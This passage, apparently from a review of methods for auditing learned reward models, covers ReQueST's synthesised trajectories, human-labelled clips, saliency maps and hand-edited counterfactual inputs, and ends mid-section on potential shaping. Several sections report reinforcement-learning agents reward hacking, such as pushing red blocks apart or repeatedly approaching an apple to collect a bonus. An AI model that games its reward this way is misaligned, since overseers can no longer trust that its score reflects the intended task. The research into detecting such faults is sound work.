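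Searching for falls in value, which the draft suggests as a way to find unexpected failures, could be misleading because an accurate value function also falls when the agent collects a reward it expected. If the value is 8 at one step and 0 at the next, the agent may have fallen into a trap or touched the coin. In a predictable game with an accurate value function, $V_t - \gamma V_{t+1}$ equals the reward at step *t*, so comparing this difference with a reward model's prediction would help distinguish the two cases. A large fall in value with no predicted reward would suggest that something unexpected happened to the agent or that one of the two networks was wrong.

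The same generator could search for sequences with a high total predicted reward if the sum of a reward model's predictions replaced the agent's value output. The agent would still choose the actions, so the search would focus on faults that this agent might already exploit and miss faults that only a differently trained agent would reach. Finding those would require the search to select the actions itself.

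## Synthesised trajectories shown to people to correct a reward model

Searching over possible actions can reveal faults in a reward model before any agent has learned to exploit them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), a method that runs such a search and asks a person to label the trajectories it finds.

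ReQueST is designed for tasks with unsafe states, such as a ditch that a mobile robot might drive into. An agent that learns by trial and error discovers the ditch by driving into it. ReQueST instead generates imaginary trajectories, some of which end in the ditch, and a person labels them. The reward model can then learn to penalise the ditch before the robot moves.

Each search amounts to a feature visualisation of the current reward model. The researchers can then use the label to check whether the predicted reward is right, which they could not do from an optimised picture alone.

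### How ReQueST builds a trajectory

Two generative models keep the trajectories plausible. One generates starting states, and the other, called a dynamics model, predicts the next state from the current state and action. Both learn from recorded behaviour without rewards, such as random actions or careful human demonstrations. Together they give the log-likelihood of a trajectory τ:

$$\log p(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

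The formula has no term for how likely the actions are, so a sudden swerve onto the grass is as plausible as steady driving, as long as the car then moves as a swerving car would. A prior trained on whole recordings of a good driver would penalise the swerve itself. A dynamics model therefore lets the search consider behaviour nobody has recorded, although the model's predictions are only reliable for situations similar to those in the recordings.

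The search looks for

$$\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where *J* is the target, for example the total predicted reward, and λ again weights plausibility against it. If λ is zero, the states do not have to follow from the actions at all.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent moves on a flat map and the dynamics model predicts its next position with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.05. A state 0.5 away from the predicted position lowers log *p* by 0.5²/(2 × 0.05²) = 50. With λ = 1, the search makes this jump only if it raises *J* by more than 50. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.5, so the search will move the agent into any such region where the predicted reward is higher by 1. A person could still label the new position correctly, even though no agent could have made the jump.

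For tasks with images, ReQueST searches over latent codes instead of pixels. A variational autoencoder supplies the codes, a recurrent network predicts each next code, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the sequence into video for the person to watch. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method for a car racing game, representing each 84-by-84-pixel image with 32 numbers. A 50-step trajectory therefore takes 1,750 numbers, including three for each action, instead of more than a million.

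### Four targets for the search

The reward model in ReQueST is an ensemble of classifiers, which means several networks trained on the same labels. For each transition, every network outputs probabilities for three classes: good, unsafe and neutral. Each class *c* has a fixed reward $R_c$, and the predicted reward is the average

$$\hat{R}(s, a, s') = \sum_c \bar{p}(c \mid s, a, s')\, R_c$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the mean of the networks' probabilities. Kazantzidis and colleagues used 10 for good, −1 for unsafe and 0 for neutral. With those values, probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 give a predicted reward of 5.9.

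This model can never predict more than 10 for one transition. Filan's regression networks could predict 1,200 for a meaningless picture, which made the error obvious. When a classifier confidently mistakes noise for success, the noise gets the same score as a real success, so the label matters even more.

ReQueST runs four searches, each with its own target:

| Search | What the target *J* measures | What a label can reveal |
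|---|---|---|
| High reward | the total predicted reward | worthless or unsafe behaviour that the model rewards |
| Low reward | the same total with its sign reversed | harmless behaviour that the model penalises |
| Disagreement | how much the networks' predictions differ | the right answer where the labels so far leave it open |
| Novelty | the distance from trajectories already labelled | errors in situations that nobody has labelled |

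The low-reward search also supplies examples of unsafe states, which a cautious agent would rarely produce. For disagreement, the target compares each of the *m* networks with their mean:

$$J(\tau) = \sum_{t} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_i(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\|\, \bar{p}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right)$$

Suppose one network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a transition being good and the other assigns 0.1, with the remaining probability on neutral. Their disagreement is 0.37. If both assign 0.5, their disagreement is zero, even though both predictions are uncertain.

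Networks that share a mistake also have low disagreement. Filan's two CoinRun networks both predicted a reward of almost zero when the coin was above the figure, so a disagreement search would have been unlikely to find this error. The high-reward and low-reward searches would miss it too. Only the novelty search might find it, if the generative models can produce a coin in that position.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes the four kinds of clip that the searches produced for a fully trained reward model in Car Racing, a game seen from above in which a car follows a road through grass. In the high-reward clip, the car drives down the road and takes a turn. In the low-reward clip, it leaves the road as quickly as possible. In the disagreement clip, it slows down at the edge of the road, the boundary between good and unsafe driving.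 In the novelty clip, it stands still.

These clips suggest that the reward model distinguishes driving on the road from driving on grass. They cannot show how it does so, because all the grass in the game is green. Kazantzidis and colleagues later changed the colours for an agent that planned with their own reward model. The agent still drove well when only the grass or only the road changed colour, but much worse when both did. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. The dynamics model had not seen the new colours either, so some of the decline may come from bad predictions of where the car would go.

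### What happens to a label

The person labels every transition in a clip, so the labels show at which step a prediction goes wrong. Suppose the ensemble assigns a transition a 0.95 probability of being good and a 0.01 probability of being unsafe, but the person labels it unsafe. The prediction is then a false positive, and an agent could visit that state to collect reward it does not deserve. The labelled transition joins the training data. After retraining, the searches run again on the new model, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied.

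Filan's adversarial training treated every optimised input as worthless, which risked mislabelling good ones. Having a person label the inputs also avoids this risk, as long as the picture is clear enough to judge.

The classifier may also make retraining more stable than it was in Filan's work. Classifiers are usually trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct class. A confident mistake that gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The gradient of this loss with respect to any class's score is bounded, so a single surprising label is less likely to overwhelm the others.

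After training, an agent uses the reward model for model predictive control. It simulates many action sequences with the dynamics model, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first few actions and then plans again.

### Tests with simulated users

In the original experiments, a program labelled the trajectories according to a known reward, and no people took part. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods that collect trajectories in the training environment, either at random or with an agent that maximises the current predicted reward. They tested each reward model in an environment with different starting states.

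The simplest task used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each trajectory was a single image, and the action was a guess at the digit. The training environment showed only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST did better than the baselines because of both its search and its generator, which could also draw digits missing from the training environment.

In the navigation task, an agent moved across a square map towards a goal region while avoiding a trap. It started close to the goal, at the lower left, in training, and close to the trap, at the upper right, in the test. The baselines soon found the goal in training and had no reason to explore further, so they never learned about the trap. ReQueST could place an imaginary agent anywhere on the map. Its reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and the resulting agent never entered the trap. Agents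 trained with the baselines failed 75% of the time. In Leike and Reddy's charts, the ReQueST agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of test runs, and the baseline agents in almost none.

These numbers depend on the change in starting position between training and test. When both used the same starting states, ReQueST had no advantage over the baselines. So the searches are mainly useful for finding errors in situations that ordinary training would not reach, and finding such errors is also the main reason to visualise a reward model.

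In Car Racing, the reward was positive for reaching new patches of road and negative for driving on grass. The ReQueST agent's reward peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. The labels are less certain in this experiment than in the others because a synthesised image has no underlying game state from which a program could calculate the true reward. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that the simulated user was instead a reward model trained on many expert and random drives. An optimised trajectory could in principle fool this model as well as the one under test.

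### Reward hacking, realism and the choice of searches

In the reward hacking experiment, which used the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues measured how often a reward model misclassified neutral or unsafe states as the goal. An agent can exploit such a false positive by going to that state and staying there.

ReQueST reduced the false positives to a low rate. The baselines' reward models had learned that moving up and to the right was good, because the goal lay in that direction from the training start, and they still predicted high reward beyond the goal. Searching for trajectories with high predicted reward leads directly to such a region. The person labels the states there as neutral or unsafe, and the next version of the model no longer rewards them. This is the clearest demonstration that visualising and labelling can correct a reward model before an agent exploits it, although the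 map has only two coordinates, so the generative models have few opportunities for error.

A further experiment varied λ. Lowering it made the trajectories more informative but less realistic, and the best balance differed between the tasks. This may be because the tasks differ in whether people can label unrealistic trajectories correctly. On the map, any position has a clear label even if the agent could not have jumped there, whereas in a picture-based task, an implausible code may decode into an image that has no correct label.

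Experiments with simulated users do not capture every drawback of a low λ. A program labels a distorted picture as quickly as a clear one, but human labellers would become slower and less consistent. The best λ for them is therefore probably higher than the experiment suggests.

Reddy and colleagues also trained reward models with some of the four searches left out. Which search helped most depended on the task and on how many labels the model had already received. MNIST, for example, has no unsafe states for a low-reward search to find. A high-reward search is more likely to expose a systematic error later in training, because the highest predicted rewards are close to arbitrary early on. The searches that helped most during training may not be the best ones for finding the remaining faults in a finished reward model.

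### Human contractors in a 3D task

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent saw a small arena in first-person colour images of 96 by 72 pixels. It had to eat two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the agent could fall off the edge of the arena, and in the other it had to avoid touching two red blocks.

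Most of the human work went into collecting data for the dynamics models. Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arenas, with instructions to avoid the unsafe parts, and together recorded about 15,000 trajectories. Each of the six arena designs needed its own dynamics model, which took about two weeks to train on eight graphics processors.

The reward model required only 10 hours of human time. A contractor watched 50-step clips and drew a curve under each one, rating how well the agent was doing at every moment from −1 to 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to −1 near an edge or a block. The first 500 clips came from random actions. Rahtz and colleagues trained a reward model on these curves, then searched for trajectories with the highest and lowest predicted reward and had the contractor draw curves for 200 of the results.

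Each search started from a real observation and adjusted only the actions, backpropagating the gradient of the predicted reward through the reward model and the dynamics model. The dynamics model therefore predicted every frame after the first. This is the strictest form of constraint, with a sequence of actions as the code, and it leaves no λ to choose. However, it does not protect the person from the dynamics model's mistakes, because the search can exploit any action sequence that makes the model wrongly predict an apple.

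When the environment had an edge to fall from, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used the true reward. Rahtz and colleagues describe this as an order-of-magnitude reduction. Even in the best case, R2D2's agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. All the falls counted for ReQueST were mistakes contractors made while recording. ReQueST's agent was less capable, eating two of the three apples on average, while R2D2's agent ate all three.

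Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, with new curves from the contractors. The final agent was about as safe as before. This is probably partly because the contractors had been told to penalise any position too close to the edge, so the reward model could learn from near misses alone to discourage falling. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks offer no such warning, such as when a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor.

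The red blocks were used to test for a form of reward hacking. The distance between them determined the R2D2 agent's reward, and the agent learned to push them apart instead of collecting apples. ReQueST's reward model computed rewards from the pictures and had learned to penalise touching the blocks, so only its agent could perform the task.

None of these comparisons shows how much the optimised clips contributed. The baselines included a version with simpler labels and one without unsafe recordings, but none that replaced the 200 optimised clips with random ones. When Rahtz and colleagues trained on fractions of the full set of curves, the agent's performance stopped improving at about 250 curves, so the number of clips was probably not the main limit on performance.

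### Where the generated video failed

In the learned simulator, apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were out of view in the first frame, the dynamics model later put them in arbitrary places, so Rahtz and colleagues changed the agent's starting positions to keep the blocks in view.

The contractors had instructions to mark a moment of video as 0 if they could not tell what was happening, and to treat a transparent or half-missing apple as absent. These rules keep people from guessing, but they also teach the reward model about simulator faults that no real camera would produce.

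The predicted reward sometimes fluctuated as an apple flickered, or failed to rise steadily as the agent approached it. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the poor video caused most of these errors. An auditor who saw only the optimised clip would struggle to tell whether the reward model or the dynamics model had caused an error. Running the reward model on real frames of a similar scene would help to identify the source.

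The searches also missed a fault in a handwritten bonus, because they optimised only the network's predicted reward. The curves reward being near an apple, so an agent that followed them would stand beside it forever. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, as it should when the agent eats the apple. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. A visualisation meant to reveal reward hacking has to include every component of the reward that the agent will pursue.

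Rahtz and colleagues found two other uses of the simulator helpful for diagnosis. They steered through it with a keyboard while watching a graph of the predicted reward, starting from a real situation in which the agent had failed. They also inspected the imagined trajectories that the agent had rejected while planning. In one case, the agent had turned away from a visible apple. One rejected trajectory led to the apple, so the agent had considered going there, but the reward model had not responded to that trajectory.

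Steering by hand gave the strongest indication of a reward model's quality. The model's error on held-out curves correlated poorly with the agent's performance. But steering by hand was too slow for comparing many models, so Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the real environment. Someone who needs to avoid unsafe behaviour in that environment could not choose settings this way.

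### Letting a person drive instead of optimising

Kazantzidis and colleagues repeated the Car Racing experiment with a human labeller and questioned whether the optimisation was worth the time it took. ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to produce each 50-step clip on their computer. Their best ReQueST model used 75 clips, which meant about four hours of waiting on top of the labelling time.

As an alternative, a person drove the car inside the learned simulator for ten 30-second episodes, sometimes driving unsafely on purpose, and the labeller judged clips from these drives. The resulting agents had a higher average return than ReQueST's at every number of labels tested. The evidence that the best model of each kind really differed is weak, since a one-sided test on ten trial drives per model gave *p* = 0.06. The car spent similar amounts of time on the grass with both models.

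The human-driven clips were also more varied than ReQueST's. Their average diversity score, which is based on how much the states within a clip differ from one another, was 25.6, compared with 14.4 for ReQueST's. On a map of all the states, ReQueST's clips formed tighter clusters but reached a few regions that the human driver had not visited. Kazantzidis and colleagues consider these regions rare situations that the agent need not prioritise.

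That is reasonable for training a driver, but an audit has a different aim. A person at the keyboard does not know where the reward model is wrong and tries situations that seem important to them. The optimiser follows the reward model's gradient and may reach a strange state that nobody would think to test. Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that the two approaches are easy to combine, with a person driving first and a few rounds of optimisation afterwards to cover what the driver missed.

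In their study's simulated pictures, the patches of road that earn a reward were not clearly visible, so the labeller inferred that the car had reached a new patch from its use of the accelerator and signs such as an approaching bend. The labels therefore describe what probably happened, and a mismatch between a label and the predicted reward does not always mean the reward model is wrong.

In a later stage, two people compared the same 600 pairs of human-driven clips and could skip any unclear pair. Both skipped 172 of them, often because the simulator had drawn something impossible or the case was ambiguous. When both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of the pairs that included unsafe driving and 23% of the others. Such labels are therefore good evidence that a reward model fails to detect unsafe driving, but weaker evidence that it ranks two safe drives wrongly. Optimised clips may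 be harder to judge, since the search tends to produce unusual behaviour.

A rough simulator can still be useful. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained one on 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, and it could barely render a bend in the road. Agents trained with it still drove surprisingly well, and performance collapsed only when the number of episodes was cut to 10. The labeller could apparently still tell road from grass, and this reward depended mostly on that distinction. A reward that depends on a small object, such as a coin, would probably need much better images.

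### Newer world models and query methods

A world model is a learned simulator of an environment, such as the combination of autoencoder and dynamics model in ReQueST. World models have improved considerably since 2022, but researchers have mostly used them for other purposes. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes systems that train a robot's policy inside the world model, where it also receives its rewards. *World-Env* (2025) generates both successful and failed attempts at robot tasks. The failures would be valuable for checking a reward model, because a person who sees only successes can't notice that the reward model also rewards failure.

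Better video would remove some of the problems that Rahtz and colleagues met, but each step of a search would take more compute. It could also make the simulator's errors harder to notice. Viewers can tell from a blurred apple that the simulator is unsure, but they would have no such cue if it showed an impossible event sharply.

Work on choosing questions for people has continued separately. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) keeps ReQueST's learned dynamics and reward ensemble but has people compare trajectories instead of labelling each step. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) compares random selection of trajectory pairs with choosing pairs from a fixed set and with generating new ones using the current learned controller. Both alternatives can outperform random selection. Choosing from a fixed set takes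 less computation and avoids impossible trajectories, but it can't reveal errors in situations missing from the set.

*CRED* (2026) extends the search to the environment. It optimises the layout of a scene together with the trajectories through it, so that a person's choice between two trajectories gives as much information as possible about the reward. In a user study with tabletop and navigation tasks, people found its questions easier to answer than those of other methods. The same idea would suit the CoinRun problem, where the untested situations differ in the position of the coin and the wall rather than in the agent's actions. The drawback is a nested search, since every candidate layout needs its own optimised trajectories.

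None of these newer studies appears to use a large video world model to look for behaviour that a trained reward model scores wrongly. ReQueST's high-reward search could be applied directly to a video world model if gradients can pass through it. Otherwise, a researcher could sample many action sequences and show people those with the highest predicted reward. The planner in the 3D task already used this kind of sampling to choose the agent's actions.

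## Saliency maps and hand-made inputs as checks on reward networks

ReQueST needs a learned simulator before anyone can inspect the reward model. Michaud and colleagues used simpler tools that start from ordinary transitions. They first drew a saliency map to form a hypothesis about what the network uses. They then edited transitions by hand to make counterfactual inputs, for which the hypothesis predicted a different output from the true reward, and checked which of the two the network's output matched. Counterfactual inputs take longer to make than saliency maps, so it makes sense to save them for hypotheses that a map has already suggested.

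*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* published heat maps of learned Atari rewards a year before the paper by Michaud and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply such methods to reward networks. The earlier paper concluded from its maps that the networks were learning relevant features. Michaud and colleagues also tested what they inferred from their maps.

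### Two ways to draw a saliency map

Gradient saliency, the simpler kind of saliency map, needs only one calculation of the predicted reward's gradient. It works best when each pixel is a separate feature, as in a simple grid where one pixel can represent a whole object.

A gradient only describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. Suppose a network predicts a reward of 1 whenever a certain pixel's brightness is below 0.2 and 0 whenever it is above 0.4. If the pixel is completely black, the gradient for that pixel is zero, although the pixel determines the predicted reward.

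Occlusion makes larger changes. The version that Michaud and colleagues used blurs one region of the picture at a time and records how much the predicted reward changes. If $B_p(s')$ is the observation with the area around position *p* blurred, the map's value at *p* is

$$S_p = \left|\hat{R}(s') - \hat{R}(B_p(s'))\right|$$

Blurring removes information about exactly where an object is and, if the input contains several successive frames, how it is moving. Blurring an area suits Atari games, where objects take up blocks of pixels and changing a single pixel may make no difference. The earlier Atari study covered squares of 3 by 3 pixels instead of blurring them. Either way, the network has to run again for every position, so a detailed map takes thousands of runs.

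Blurring an empty patch of background leaves the image unchanged, so occlusion by blurring cannot show that a network responds to the absence of an object. Michaud and colleagues also tried several other techniques, including integrated gradients, which had worked on Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent, but these performed poorly on their reward networks.

### A reward for goals that are out of sight

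The first test used a gridworld, a simple game on a grid, shown as greyscale images of 11 by 11 pixels. In the version called CoinFlipGoal, a goal block appears at random in either the top left or the bottom right at the start of each episode. The agent earns 1 when it covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward network received the observations before and after each step, *s* and *s′*, and learned the reward by regression on an expert's transitions.

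The gradient was far larger for the pixels of *s′* than for those of *s*. This was surprising, because the game's own code uses both observations. The researchers therefore guessed that the network had learned a different rule:

- **True rule:** the reward is 1 if the agent in *s′* covers a goal that was visible in *s*, and 0 otherwise.
- **Suspected rule:** the reward is 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in *s′*, and 1 otherwise.

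Both rules give the right answer in ordinary play, because there is only one goal and it disappears from view when the agent covers it. Three edited transitions separated them:

| Transition | True rule | Suspected rule | Network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | about 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent reaching one | 1 | 0 | about 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | 0 | a large negative number |

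The first two results match the suspected rule. The third matches neither, and suggests that the network subtracts something for every visible goal. "One minus the number of visible goals" would explain all three results, but it isn't exact. In a second environment, TwoGoals, where both corners contain a goal, the formula gives −1 when the agent is on neither goal, but the network's predictions were only slightly negative.

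An optimised input would probably not have revealed this fault if a generative prior had kept the search close to ordinary play. The highest-scoring plausible transition shows the agent covering the only goal, which a correct network would also reward. A search for the lowest predicted reward without a prior might have revealed it, since that search could have filled the picture with goals. Michaud and colleagues ran neither search.

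### Good policies from the faulty reward

The next experiment tested whether the fault affected behaviour. Michaud and colleagues trained agents in both environments with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using either the true reward or the learned one, and measured how much true reward each agent earned. In each environment, the two kinds of agent earned almost the same amount, even though the learned reward's values in TwoGoals were badly wrong.

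In TwoGoals, the network predicted about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere. Reaching a goal was still the best thing the agent could do under these predictions, as it is under the true reward. Different reward functions can favour the same behaviour, so a wrong prediction does not always lead to a bad policy.

Michaud and colleagues describe this as luck, and suggest a case in which the learned reward would mislead the agent. If the environment contained an object that removed all the goals when the agent reached it, the learned reward would encourage the agent to go there, and the agent would then earn no true reward. They did not build this environment, but the outcome follows fairly directly from the network's prediction of about 1 when no goal is present.

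Other faulty rewards do harm the policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models trained on preferences performed well on held-out data, but the policies trained on them had low success rates. The learned rewards consistently scored these policies above policies trained on the true reward, so the agents had optimised the learned reward successfully and the fault was in the reward. In one task, a robot arm moves near a person's head, and the gradient for a correct reward should become negative as soon as the arm goes behind the head. Saliency maps showed that the learned reward could weight such a feature wrongly. The sign of the gradient matters here, and a map of only its size would not show it.

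### Why one Atari network used the score display

Michaud and colleagues also trained reward networks for two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. Each network received the four latest frames and learned to predict 1 on steps that scored a point and 0 on all others. The occlusion maps usually highlighted the ball in Breakout and most consistently highlighted the score display in Seaquest.

The difference comes from when each game updates its display. Seaquest updates the score on the same step as the reward, so the new digits already appear in *s′*. The network can predict the reward by detecting whether the digits have changed between frames, without interpreting them or using anything else in the game. Breakout updates the score one step after the reward, too late for the change to appear in *s′*. Its network has to use other signs, such as whether the ball is close to the bricks and moving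 towards them.

To test this explanation, the researchers removed the score from the frames without retraining the networks. The Breakout network still predicted 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest network's predictions became much noisier. The researchers recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning on Atari games, because real tasks rarely show the reward on screen.

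A Seaquest reward network can learn to use parts of the picture other than the score digits. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) found that its Seaquest network responded mostly to nearby enemies and the player's submarine. That network learned from ranked trajectories instead of the reward at each step, so a change in the digits at one moment would have been less useful.

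Finally, Michaud and colleagues trained agents for 10 million steps with and without the score on the screen. The learned reward always came from a network trained with the score visible. The table gives the true return of each agent:

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
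| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

Without the score, the Seaquest agent's return was only 24% lower than with it visible, so the reward network's dependence on the score did not make its reward useless when the score was hidden. The Breakout agent's return fell by 37%, although removing the score had not affected its reward network's predictions. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the score, so part of the decline is unrelated to the reward networks. The table does not show how much results vary between training runs, so small differences are hard to interpret. The maps correctly predicted which network's output would change, but not which agent's return would fall more.

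Even with the score visible, agents trained on the learned rewards earned less than half the return of agents trained on the true reward. The score gave the Seaquest network an almost perfect clue to the reward, so the saliency maps do not explain this gap.

### Checking claims based on saliency maps

Researchers often treat a saliency map as the explanation without testing it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

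They then tested several such claims by changing the game's state. They used a special version of the Atari games in which they could move an object or alter a number, and the game then drew the frame as usual. By contrast, the game would never draw a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may be unreliable.

Atrey and colleagues also tested the score display in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient to the agent as the figure it controlled. They reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it at one value, or made it count down. The agent's performance worsened by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the display hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the display affected the agent, but saliency intensity did not indicate how much changing the display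 would affect performance.

Watching the saliency maps suggested another hypothesis, that enemies were more salient when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Edits can mislead too. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for an edit that unintentionally changes other relevant things, as when moving a player also changes its distance from every enemy. Filan's coin above the figure has this problem. In the gridworld, adding a goal block also changes the overall brightness of the picture, so the three edits do not show whether the network responds to goal blocks in particular or to any pixels of a similar shade. Adding a block of a different shade would help to distinguish the two.

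All these experiments concern agents rather than reward models. The objections still apply, because a saliency map for a reward network works the same way and people are just as likely to see patterns in it.

### Choosing pairs of trajectories automatically

Making edits by hand is slow, and an edited picture may show a situation that no sequence of actions could produce. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert change the actions instead in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. Their method shows a person two short trajectories that begin in the same state, with the average predicted reward of each. Both trajectories are possible because the environment generates them. If a car that drives straight receives 4 and one that swerves receives 2, for example, this suggests that the reward model penalises swerving.

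There are many possible pairs, so a program has to choose which ones to show. It scores each pair on six criteria taken from research on explanations:

| Criterion | What raises a pair's score |
|---|---|
| Validity | a large difference between the two average predicted rewards |
| Proximity | similar positions, actions and surroundings in the two trajectories |
| Diversity | a length, starting time or direction of change unlike those of earlier pairs |
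| State importance | a starting state in which the policy strongly prefers some actions |
| Realisticness | a higher predicted reward for the alternative than for the original |
| Sparsity | short trajectories |

The program rescales each criterion to about 0 to 1 and adds them with adjustable weights. The criteria often conflict because very similar trajectories usually receive similar rewards.

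Wehner and colleagues' "realisticness" criterion favours trajectories with a high predicted reward, whether or not people would consider the behaviour normal. They reason that a policy trained on the reward model would be more likely to produce such trajectories. The criterion is useful for finding behaviour that an agent might learn, but less useful for finding good behaviour that the model wrongly penalises.

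The search adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible sequences of moves in games. It treats each state of the original trajectory as a possible starting point and builds an alternative from there:

1. Choose a partly explored sequence of actions, balancing sequences that have scored well against ones the search has rarely tried.
2. Extend it by one action, which can be to stop.
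3. Continue with random actions until the trajectory ends, and score the resulting pair on the six criteria.
4. Use this score to update the estimates for all the actions that led there.

After ten rounds, the program commits to the best next action and repeats the process until the alternative is complete. It then keeps the best pair from all the starting points. Unlike the searches in ReQueST, this search needs no gradients, but it requires an environment that can return to earlier states. To save time, it ignores actions that the trained policy almost never takes. If the reward model wrongly penalises an action, the policy will have learned to avoid it, and the search may never reveal the mistake.

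### A network in place of a human reader

Wehner and colleagues tested their method in a gridworld that represents a burning building. The agent earns 10 for each of seven people it rescues and 1 for each step on which it uses a fire extinguisher. They learned a reward function from 1,000 expert trajectories and generated pairs to explain it.

The test used a small neural network in place of human readers. The network trained on 800 pairs and then predicted the rewards of trajectories in new pairs. Its input was 46 handmade features of each trajectory, such as the number of people saved and the average distance to the nearest person, rather than the trajectory itself. Wehner and colleagues measured how well its predictions correlated with the learned rewards.

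Pairs from the tree search led to the best predictions, followed by those from a simpler method that deviates from the original for a few steps and then follows the policy. Randomly generated pairs were much less informative. Even with the best pairs, the correlation was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than 36% of the variation in rewards. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was noisy, and that the features or the number of examples may have been insufficient.

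The ranking of the methods also depended on the model used to compare them. With a linear model instead of the neural network, correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and the simpler method did better than the tree search. If the ranking changes with the kind of model, neither model is a reliable guide to which explanations would help a person. A person would also see far fewer than 800 pairs.

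The random pairs show that the choice of pairs matters, but the experiment did not compare pairs with single trajectories, so it does not show whether the contrast between two trajectories helps. It also did not include a reward function with a known fault for the reader to find, and noticing a rare mistake is a different skill from predicting rewards for typical trajectories.

The tree search's trajectories were only 2.8 steps long on average. This makes them easy to compare but less suited to showing how the model rewards behaviour over many steps, which was one of the reasons for using trajectories. Larger environments remain a challenge for such methods. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari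 games.

### Known answers and untested ideas

A person who edits a transition usually knows its correct reward, unlike someone looking at an optimised input. If little else has changed, they can also trace a change in the prediction to the edit. A picture from Seaquest with a high predicted reward might show both a destroyed enemy and a new score, and a person would have to remove one of them to find out which the prediction depends on. Edits can also reveal predicted rewards that are too low, as with Filan's coins.

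The disadvantage of hand-made inputs is that someone has to think of the right edit. Michaud and colleagues had a good starting point in the gridworld, because they knew the true rule and the saliency map contradicted it. A reward model trained on human preferences has no such rule to compare with. The number of possible edits also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. A network that passes every test people run may still fail on one that nobody tried, and Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could create a false sense of security.

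Recent work on reward models for chatbots tries to automate guessing what earns a high reward. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to look at two answers and suggest why one received a higher reward. They tested each suggestion by adding the supposed advantage to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. After the language model was trained on the results of such tests, its suggestions passed both tests in 38% to 48% of cases, depending on the models involved.

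More than half of the suggestions therefore failed, although each sounded like a reasonable explanation. Some of the successes may also be luck. If irrelevant edits were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, and the two tests were independent, a quarter of worthless suggestions would pass both. Automation can produce many more hypotheses than a person would, but it can only test the ones the language model proposes.

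Automatic editing also makes unintended changes more likely. A language model asked to make an answer more polite might also make it longer or correct its spelling. *RATE* (2024) checks for this by rewriting the rewritten text, to see whether the process changes anything besides the intended feature. A researcher could check edited pictures in a similar way, by removing a coin from a CoinRun transition, painting it back in and running the reward model again. If the predicted reward did not return to its original value, the editing must have affected the prediction.

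## Reward functions that look different but reward the same behaviour

Michaud and colleagues attribute their gridworld agents' good behaviour under a faulty learned reward to luck. Potential shaping, however, is a kind of change to a reward function that always leaves the best policy unchanged, even though it can alter the reward of every transition by arbitrarily large amounts. A reward model may therefore give its highest score to a transition that the agent only passes through on its way to something else.

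### How the added terms cancel

Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. The shaped reward is

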